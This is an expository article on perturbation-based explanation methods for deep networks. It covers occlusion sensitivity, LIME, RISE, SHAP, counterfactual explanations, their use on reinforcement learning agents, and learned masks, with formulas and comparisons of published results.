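# Explaining deep models by perturbing their inputs: from image classifiers to reinforcement learning agents

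## What a perturbation explanation asks of a model

Perturbation-based explanation identifies which parts of an input a trained model relies on. A researcher changes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Suppose an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, labels a photograph "dog". If the label disappears when a grey square covers the dog, the classifier relied on the pixels under the square. If the label stays when the square covers the lawn, the lawn probably did not matter. The approach started with images, and *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) describes its spread to video, text, software code and reinforcement learning, where the model is an agent that chooses actions in an environment such as a video game.

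Such methods are needed because a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in a deep neural network. The network computes a function $f: X \to Y$, from a space of inputs to a space of outputs, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Someone with access to the network can read every number in those layers and still not know why it labelled a given photograph "dog". A good test score does not show what the network relies on either. Ivanovs and colleagues retell the case of a classifier that recognised horses with unusually high precision in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection. Some of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and the classifier had learned to detect the tag. It would miss a horse without the tag and report a horse when someone added the tag to a picture of a car.

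### The recipe and its three choices

Write $x$ for the original input and $f_c(x)$ for the output of interest, say the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. The researcher chooses a part $i$ of the input, replaces its content to get an altered input $x^{(i)}$, runs the model on that, and records the difference

$$S_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(i)}).$$

If the probability of "dog" drops from 0.92 to 0.35 when the square covers the dog's head, the head scores 0.57. The model's weights stay fixed, and the researcher never has to look at them. The method only requires sending inputs and reading outputs, so it works on almost any architecture.

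Every perturbation method must choose which part of the input to change, what to replace it with, and which change in the output to measure.

The choice of which unit to change determines the explanation's resolution. In a photograph the unit may be a pixel, a square patch or an irregular region; in a sentence it may be a word, and on a chessboard a piece. Changing a single pixel rarely affects an image classifier's output, while a large patch may cover two objects, which then share a single score.

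Removing information from an input is harder than it looks, because most networks can't accept a missing value. An image classifier requires a number at every pixel, so a researcher has to fill the removed region with a replacement value, such as black, grey, a blur of the original, random noise, or the output of a generative model. A bad replacement value can produce an input so unlike the training data that the model's output means little. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue for averaging the model's output over many replacement values, drawn from the distribution of the missing features given the remaining ones. They find that this is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Nobody knows that distribution exactly for photographs, so practical methods approximate it or do without it.

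Whether a perturbation's effect is visible can depend on which output is measured. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives them logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, of 10 and 0. A perturbation that lowers the first logit to 8 changes the raw score considerably, but the first class's probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.99966. Other methods record the model's loss or whether the top label changed.

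Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods into a scheme close to this one, then recombined its options to build and compare more than 60 new methods. Their scheme takes the units of the input as given and adds a choice about how to summarise many removals in one score per unit. This choice matters when, for example, a photograph contains two dogs and either alone is enough for the label. Covering one dog at a time leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero. Covering both would reveal the dependence, but testing every combination is infeasible because even a coarse 7-by-7 grid of patches allows $2^{49}$ of them, about 563 trillion. Some methods sample combinations at random or search for a small decisive set. Others remove one region at a time, despite the error this can cause.

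### Which parts matter, and what would have to differ

Researchers perturb inputs to answer two questions. The first is which parts of the input an output depends on. The usual answer is a saliency map, a picture that scores each input region by how much it matters to one output. The second is how the input would have to differ for the output to change. The answer is a counterfactual input, an altered input close to the original on which the model gives a different output.

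Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the counterfactual version a widely used formulation. Their opening example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 whose loan application fails and who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, one looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

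where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance between inputs.

The result depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and then searched for the changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the search with ordinary squared distance raised the grade average to 5.3 (off the usual scale) and the exam score to 28.9, and changed the race to white. With a distance that divides each variable by its typical spread and favours changing few variables, the search left the grade average alone, raised the exam score to 33.5 and again changed the race.

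For the white students, the search with this better distance changed only the exam score, although the same network made the predictions for both groups. Wachter and colleagues conclude that when a counterfactual changes a variable, this is evidence that the decision depends on it, but when a variable stays the same, this is not evidence that it is irrelevant, because the search returns only one nearby change that alters the output and there may be others. A saliency map scores every region, but a score of zero doesn't prove that a region is irrelevant either, as the photograph with two dogs showed. A map is also less informative about alternatives, because nobody can tell from a high score on the dog's head what would have to appear there for the classifier to answer "cat".

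### Gradients and finite changes

Saliency maps can also come from gradients, which Covert and colleagues describe as perturbations of infinitesimal size. The gradient $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes with pixel $i$ at its current value, whereas a finite perturbation changes a pixel, or a whole region, by a large amount. The two are guaranteed to agree only where the function is close to linear between the original and the altered input. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 3$. The gradient is zero, because a small change in $x$ leaves the output at 1, yet replacing $x$ with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. A confident classifier's output is often flat in this way around its input. Gradients take only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but they require access to its internals, and Ivanovs and colleagues report that they tend to be noisy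 in large networks. Some methods that modify the backward pass produce the same map whatever the network's parameters. Perturbation avoids these problems, but it requires many runs of the model and depends on the choice of replacement value, which a gradient does not need.

### Two senses of "counterfactual"

In the study of causation, a counterfactual is a claim about how the world would have turned out if something in it had been different, including the consequences of that difference. A counterfactual input is a weaker claim, about what a fixed function would output if its input were different. Wachter and colleagues use a definition that holds all other variables constant, and they acknowledge that this treats the variables as independent of one another.

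Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a loan example to show the gap between changing a model's input and acting in the world. A bank's model approves an applicant when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. Someone with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 scores 200,000 and is rejected. If only one input changes, the applicant needs a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that the balance equals 0.3 times the salary plus a personal constant, here 2,500. Raising the salary to 85,000 then also raises the balance to 28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of 10,000 dollars, not the 25,000 calculated by changing salary alone. Dependencies between inputs can also cancel the benefit of a change. In another example, the recommendation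 is to move a rice paddy uphill, but the air there is cooler, so the predicted yield may not improve at all.

The altered input correctly described the model's behaviour, since a person with a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 25,000 would get the loan, but it doesn't show how the balance changes when the salary does. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* that the model and the world also differ in the output. The model computes its prediction from the input, so the prediction is always an effect of the input, but the real quantity being predicted may cause the input or share a cause with it. For example, a tumour causes the shadow on a scan, so painting out the shadow changes the model's diagnosis without affecting the tumour. The causal tone of common explanations makes this easy to forget, as *Towards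 Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) warns, and people end up using statements about a model as statements about the world.

Wachter and colleagues defend the weaker sense because accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and someone who only wants to check whether a bank used wrong data does not need one. The weaker sense is also useful for explaining a model, because anyone can verify the claim by running the model. But "the output changes when these pixels change" does not imply "the agent would act differently if this object were gone". In a video game, removing an object would alter other parts of the screen too. An intervention on game state, which changes the simulator's variables and lets it redraw the screen, comes closer to the causal sense.

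### From classifiers to agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, or a partial view of it such as a game screen, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$, for instance the points it has just scored. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

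$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i,$$

where $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$ balances near rewards against distant ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the next one counts for about 0.37 of its face value. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return.

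Three more quantities, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define, describe how good a situation or a move is. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in that state and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them,

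$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

If a policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the action values are 10 and 5, the state value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Going left has an advantage of 1 and going right an advantage of −4.

Agents differ in which of these quantities their networks compute. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates an action value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In an actor-critic agent, the actor outputs the policy, and the critic estimates the state value, which helps to judge actions during training. In both designs, the value estimates can differ noticeably from the return the agent later collects.

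A policy network maps an input to scores, as a classifier does, so the same perturbation method works on it unchanged. The results are harder to interpret, partly because an agent's outputs have different meanings. Covering an object on the screen could lower the critic's estimate without changing the action probabilities, which would suggest that the object matters to how well the game is going but doesn't influence the next move. In a DQN, all the action values could fall together, leaving the same action with the highest value. A saliency map of an agent therefore applies to one specified output, and maps for two outputs of the same network may disagree.

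Many agents also have a memory of earlier frames. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so designers feed the network a stack of recent frames or give it an internal state that it carries from step to step. If a researcher erases the ball from only the newest frame, the network still has information about its earlier positions. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the current state cannot fully explain an action because the past also plays a role. In their example, a grid-world agent moves right because it picked up a blue key some time ago and is heading for the blue lock. I think this depends on the agent's design. A network without memory can act on the key only if its present input contains some trace of it, such as an inventory display, and perturbing that trace would reveal the key's influence. If the network has memory, it may keep a record of the key only in its internal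 state, where no edit to the current frame would reveal it.

Finally, unlike a classifier's labels, an agent's actions change its later inputs. A perturbation that flips one action may change the rest of the game, or the agent may correct itself a step later and lose nothing. The change in output at a single step does not distinguish these cases. A researcher can instead let the game continue and compare returns, but that takes far more computation and mixes the effect of the perturbation with everything that happens afterwards. Counterfactuals are also harder to choose for agents, because two game states that look alike may be many moves apart. Gajcin and Dusparic also propose extending counterfactual explanations from single actions to plans and whole policies. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car is more likely to ask why the car took this route than why the steering angle changed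 slightly.

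## Hiding patches and random regions of an image

The simplest way to perturb a photograph is to cover one square of it, record the model's output, and repeat with the square in a new position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced this technique, known as occlusion sensitivity, to test whether a classifier found the object in a picture or only used its surroundings. Later methods hide many regions at once, which takes more runs of the model but can reveal dependences that a single square misses.

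### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus worked with a convolutional network, a type of network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image. It took a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and gave a probability to each of 1,000 classes. They had trained it on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet 2012, a standard collection. To make a map for one photograph, they proceeded as follows:

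1. Choose the class to explain, here the correct one.
2. Cover part of the photograph with a grey square and run the network.
3. Record the probability of the chosen class at that position of the square.
4. Move the square and repeat until it has visited the whole picture.

The recorded probabilities, laid out by position, form the map. A low value means that the network needed what the square was covering.

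In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus also identified the filter that responded most strongly to each photograph. In a picture of a car, that filter responded to lettering, but the output depended most on a wheel. In a picture with several objects, the filter responded to human faces, while the output depended on a dog. So the filter that responds most strongly to an image doesn't always show what the network's output depends on.

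They concluded that the network does locate objects. Their published evidence is three photographs, with no count over the whole collection. This shows that the network can rely on the object, but not how often it does. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would presumably have passed the same test on any untagged horse picture it still classified correctly.

The size of the square affects the resulting map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, pasted a tennis ball onto a black background at two sizes, 19 and 84 pixels across, and tried squares from 5 to 53 pixels wide. For the large ball, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave a blank map, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the classifier to recognise it. For the small ball, the region marked as important grew with the square until it was larger than the ball. The right square size depends on the size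 of the object, so a researcher who doesn't know what the network relies on can't choose it in advance.

Small changes in the width of the square also matter. On 1,735 ImageNet photographs, Bansal and colleagues found that changing the width by one pixel left the maps looking almost the same, but when they used those maps to locate the main object, the error varied by about 10 per cent of its average.

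### LIME: a linear model fitted to random deletions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It hides random combinations of regions and then fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from which regions are visible. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the public code does this for a photograph by default:

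1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour and brightness. A typical photograph gives about 100.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, toss a coin for every superpixel, and if it comes up tails, replace the superpixel with its own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model to the results and highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

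Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if it is hidden. Apart from a small penalty on large coefficients, LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 .$$

The weight $\pi_i$ makes copies close to the original count for more. If a fraction $t$ of the superpixels is hidden, the default weight is

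$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t}\,)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25 .$$

A copy with half its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.50, and a copy with nine tenths hidden has a weight of 0.02. With these defaults, however, the explanation is less local than the method's name implies. If each of 100 superpixels is hidden with probability one half, about 96 per cent of the copies have between 40 and 60 superpixels hidden, so the fit mostly describes how the classifier behaves on images that are about half hidden. The original paper's procedure also draws the number of visible regions at random, which produces more copies close to the original image.

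To test whether LIME finds what a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues needed models whose workings they already knew. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to judge whether book and DVD reviews were positive, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because this often didn't change the prediction. The test is good evidence for LIME on small models and on text, which divides naturally into words, but weaker evidence for photographs, where someone has to choose the units.

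Their best-known experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As intended, it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the superpixels LIME highlighted in the same ten photographs.

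| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the same ten photographs a second time. The flaw also suited the method, since snow covers a visible region that a superpixel can capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where hiding individual superpixels will not reveal that the colour of the whole picture is the reason.

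The division into superpixels also affects the scores. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 when every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies across $p$ superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. For the same detector, the coefficient is therefore about 1 if the shape lies inside one superpixel, but only about 0.125 for each superpixel if it is spread over four. Their formula also suggests that an important region of nearly uniform colour can score close to zero, because replacing it with its average colour barely changes the image.

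*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME highlighted varied strongly with the algorithm. Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the regions a human had marked. This doesn't settle which algorithm gives the most faithful explanation, because the classifier may not have used the regions a human would. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports misleading superpixels in medical images, in noisy pictures and where one object partly covers another, and lets the user draw the superpixels by hand instead. This helps a user who already suspects a particular region, but it makes the explanation depend on that suspicion.

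### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid superpixels altogether. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) darkens random parts of the picture and gives each pixel the average score that the classifier produced when that pixel was visible. Write $I$ for the image, $M$ for a random mask with the value 1 where the picture is visible and 0 where it is black, and $I \odot M$ for their product, pixel by pixel. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

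$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(I \odot M) \;\big|\; M(\lambda) = 1 \,\big].$$

RISE estimates this average by drawing $N$ masks and computing

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, 0.5 if each part is as likely to be visible as hidden. The map is therefore a sum of masks, each weighted by the score that the classifier gave to the picture under it.

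Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a 7-by-7 grid, setting each cell to 0 or 1 at random. They use smooth interpolation to enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop a 224-by-224 window at a random offset. This produces soft light and dark patches whose edges fall in a different place each time. Switching each pixel on or off independently would create small, scattered changes, which can change a classifier's output erratically. There would also be far too many possible masks to sample well.

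One of their examples is a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet50 network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep.

In the main experiment, Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE's maps of the ImageNet validation photographs with those from LIME, a sliding 64-pixel square, and Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's internal activations and gradients. They scored each map by deletion, the average class probability as pixels are removed from highest-ranked to lowest, and by insertion, the average as pixels are restored in the same order. The table gives the results for ResNet50. The number of runs for the sliding square is calculated from its size and 8-pixel step, assuming the square stays inside the picture.

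| Method | Model runs per map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also came first on both scores with VGG16, an older network, for which it used 4,000 masks. But RISE ran the model eight times as often as LIME and about eighteen times as often as the sliding square, so the comparison does not show which method works best with the same number of runs.

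Another test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest point of a map falls inside a box that a human has drawn around the object. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with VGG16, RISE scored 87.3 per cent, against 80.0 per cent for the best competitor. With ResNet50 it scored 88.9 per cent, slightly below the 90.6 per cent of a method with access to the network's internals. Petsiuk and colleagues have good reason to give this test less weight. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct map will point at the road and fail the test.

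### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. Let the members join one at a time, credit each with the change in earnings on joining, and average over all possible orders. For a photograph, the members are regions and the earnings are the classifier's output. If $F$ is the set of all regions and $f(S)$ the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, region $i$ receives

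$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!} \,\big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It defines $f(S)$ as the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. They prove that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have these three properties:

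- **Local accuracy:** the scores plus a baseline add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

The theorem is a reason to choose Shapley values over other additive scores, but not to use an additive score in the first place. It also doesn't specify how to compute $f(S)$. In practice, Lundberg and Lee often assume that features are independent, which is clearly false for neighbouring parts of a photograph.

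An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of regions, which is rarely feasible. Kernel SHAP, their approximation for arbitrary models, uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME but replaces LIME's weights. With $M$ regions of which $k$ are visible, a mask receives the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\, k\, (M-k)}.$$

For ten regions, a mask that shows only one region or hides only one has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that shows five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases. LIME's weights instead fall as more regions are hidden, and Lundberg and Lee point out that its scores can therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

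They also asked people to divide credit. In one story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group wins one dollar for each correct answer by its best member. The Shapley values divide the five dollars into 3, 2 and 0. The most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives, both in this story (52 participants) and in another about a sickness score (30 participants). This supports the idea that Shapley values seem fair to people who fully understand the problem. It is weak evidence about photographs, where no participant could say what the right answer is.

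### The same classifier under all four methods

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. The output is 1 for three of the four possible masks.

As with the two dogs, hiding either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion sensitivity gives both features a score of 0.

The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two orders. A raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.5, and B's is the same.

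A linear fit that weights all four masks equally scores A as the average output with A visible, 1, minus the average with A hidden, 0.5. A therefore scores 0.5 again, and so does B. The intercept is 0.25, so the fitted model predicts 1.25 for the intact photograph, where the true output is 1. Shapley values avoid this error because the two scores of 0.5 add up to the whole rise in output from 0 to 1.

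When each part is visible half the time, RISE gives A a score of 1, because the output is always 1 when A is visible. An irrelevant pixel scores 0.75, the average output over all masks. That 0.75 does not indicate importance, because RISE scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

RISE and LIME are closely related. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when all masks have equal weight, LIME's coefficient for a region is twice the difference between its RISE score, which is the average output with that region visible, and the overall average output. For example, a RISE score of 1 and an overall average of 0.75 give a coefficient of 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. In this equal-weight case, the two methods would rank the regions identically if they used the same regions and replacement value and hid each region with probability 1/2. Much of the difference between their maps must therefore come from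 how they divide the image and what they put in place of the hidden parts.

The averages also lose something. Compare a second classifier that outputs 1 only if A and B are both visible:

| Method | Either is enough: A and B | Irrelevant pixel | Both are needed: A and B | Irrelevant pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally weighted linear fit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
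| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Shapley values and the linear fit give the two classifiers identical scores, although one needs both features and the other needs only one. Hiding one region at a time distinguishes them, but it detects neither feature when either one is enough. A single number per region cannot describe how regions combine, so the choice of method depends on whether it would be worse to miss a redundant feature or to misread how the features interact.

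### Cost and stability

The number of classifier runs a sliding square needs depends on how far it moves each time. Bansal and colleagues moved a 29-pixel square in steps of 3 pixels, which took 4,356 runs for one map. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues reported that one LIME explanation of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits when they treated pixels as the units. This much computation is tolerable for a handful of photographs, but it is a serious obstacle for an agent that sees thousands of frames in a game. When Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tuned such methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, they used only 10 game states instead of 1,000, and a main reason was the long running times of LIME and RISE.

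Another drawback of random sampling is that two maps of the same prediction can differ. In the example where either feature is enough, the RISE score of the irrelevant pixel has a standard error of about 0.10 with 100 masks and 0.01 with 8,000. Both errors are smaller than the gap of 0.25 between relevant and irrelevant pixels, but in a real photograph one small region usually changes the output much less. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues show such failures, in which RISE finds the important region but leaves noise across the background.

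Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's maps also often changed when they changed only the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires includes the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default setting. This bound is surely far larger than necessary, but it doesn't show that 1,000 copies are enough.

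*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compared maps from five random batches of 500 copies. The maps were more alike when a generative model filled in the hidden superpixels with plausible content. This suggests that the maps are unstable partly because the classifier is given unnatural pictures.

LIME is far more sensitive to the choice of segmentation than to the random seed. When Bansal and colleagues varied the number of superpixels, LIME's average insertion score varied about 130 times as much as when they varied the seed. They also found that averages over many explanations can hide how much individual ones change. For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.0005 in the average deletion score over three runs with ResNet50. This shows that the average is stable, but individual maps could still vary between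 runs.

### Current use

RISE is still used to explain object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for such systems, describes it as applicable to any vision model. RISE only needs a number to weight each mask, so it isn't limited to class probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues had already used the probability of a single word in an image caption, and made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same street scene. The survey correctly describes RISE's maps as smooth, which is due to the soft masks, but it also calls them free of noise, and the failures that Petsiuk and colleagues published show that they aren't always.

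## Learning which pixels to remove and what to put in their place

Methods that use sliding squares or random masks choose each region without using the results of earlier trials. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) instead adjust the mask step by step until it covers a small region whose removal sharply lowers the class score. This takes a few hundred steps rather than thousands of random masks, but the search also exploits any weakness in the classifier, including its odd responses to blurred or greyed-out images. Researchers therefore began to study what to put in place of the removed pixels as a separate problem.

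### The mask as a variable

Let the mask $m$ give each pixel $u$ a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. Values in between mix the original picture $x$ with a replacement $r$:

$$\Phi(x;m)(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,r(u).$$

The replacement can be an average colour or random noise. Fong and Vedaldi mostly use blur, where a lower mask value means a stronger blur at that pixel. In what they call the deletion game, they look for the mask that solves

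$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m)).$$

The first term adds up how much of the picture the mask deletes, and the second is the class probability that remains. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily deletion is penalized. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, deleting 100 cells of the mask adds 0.1 to the first term, so the deletion reduces the sum of the two terms only if the class probability falls by more than 0.1.

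The preservation game reverses the goal and keeps as little of the picture as possible while the class score stays high:

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m)).$$

The two games can select very different regions. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows this with a photograph of seals. A small region with parts of one seal's face and whiskers was enough for the classifier to label the image "seal" with over 90 per cent confidence, but the mask had to remove a much larger region to prevent that label. Because the deletion game can remove several regions at once, it can reveal redundant evidence that is missed by covering one region at a time.

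Fong and Vedaldi solve both problems by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every mask value slightly to lower the objective. They describe the method as applicable to any black box, but it needs the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so someone who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its answers can't use it in this form.

### Masks that fool the network

A mask for a 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 adjustable numbers, enough to draw fine patterns, and such patterns can fool neural networks. An adversarial example is a picture with small, deliberately chosen changes, often invisible to a person, that make a network give a wrong answer. The deletion game favours these changes because they lower the class score while deleting almost nothing. In a photograph of a cup, Fong and Vedaldi's mask drew swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it left a pole intact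 and added sharp artefacts to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that such masks reveal something true about the network, but the masks don't show what it relies on in ordinary pictures.

To make these patterns harder to find, they changed the objective to

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[ f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);m)) \big].$$

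The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. With their setting of $\beta = 3$, a sudden jump from 0 to 1 adds a penalty of 1, while four steps of 0.25 add about 0.06 in total, so soft edges are penalised less. The third term averages the class score over small random shifts $\tau$ of up to three pixels between picture and mask, so a pattern that fools the network only when it lines up exactly with the picture no longer helps. They also learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, then enlarge and blur it, which leaves too little detail for fine patterns.

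Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method didn't produce useful maps when objects were very small, which they attributed to the penalties on size and roughness.

### What the learned masks found

Fong and Vedaldi ran most of their tests on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In a photograph of a truck, a rival method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the correct class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered that probability sharply. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and left the jar of sauce visible. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suspect the training pictures for this class contain more spoons than jars, and the pictures they examined seemed to support this.

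They also used the maps to test whether the eyes or the feet were more important for classifying animals. They compared the mask values around each in 3,558 pictures from 76 animal classes. On average, the eyes were more important in every class, by a large margin for tigers and a small one for bison.

To check whether the masks depended on blur, they simplified the masks for 5,000 pictures and applied them with blur, a constant colour and noise. The class score fell quickly with all three, which makes it less likely that the masks relied on some peculiarity of blur, although all three produce unnatural pictures. They also drew a box around the important region and found that their method needed the smallest boxes, on average, to lower the score by 80 to 99 per cent. This test is less independent because they had optimised the masks for nearly the same goal with the same blur.

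The masks were less successful at finding whole objects. When Fong and Vedaldi used them to draw boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the boxes missed the main object in 43.1 per cent of the pictures, compared with 48.6 per cent for occlusion and 38.7 per cent for the best method. In the pointing game on COCO, a collection of crowded everyday scenes, the masks scored 37.5 per cent and occlusion scored 44.5 per cent. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well on these tests, since a mask that covers only an animal's face can be a correct explanation but a poor outline of the animal.

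### Fixing the area

The objective adds up a class score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and nothing determines which weights are right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For a fraction $a$ of the picture's $|\Omega|$ pixels, they look for the mask

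$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\arg\max}\; f_c(\Phi(x;m)),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains only sufficiently smooth masks and $f_c$ is now the logit of the class. They repeat the search for several areas and select the smallest that reaches a chosen score $f_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x;m_a)) \ge f_0\}.$$

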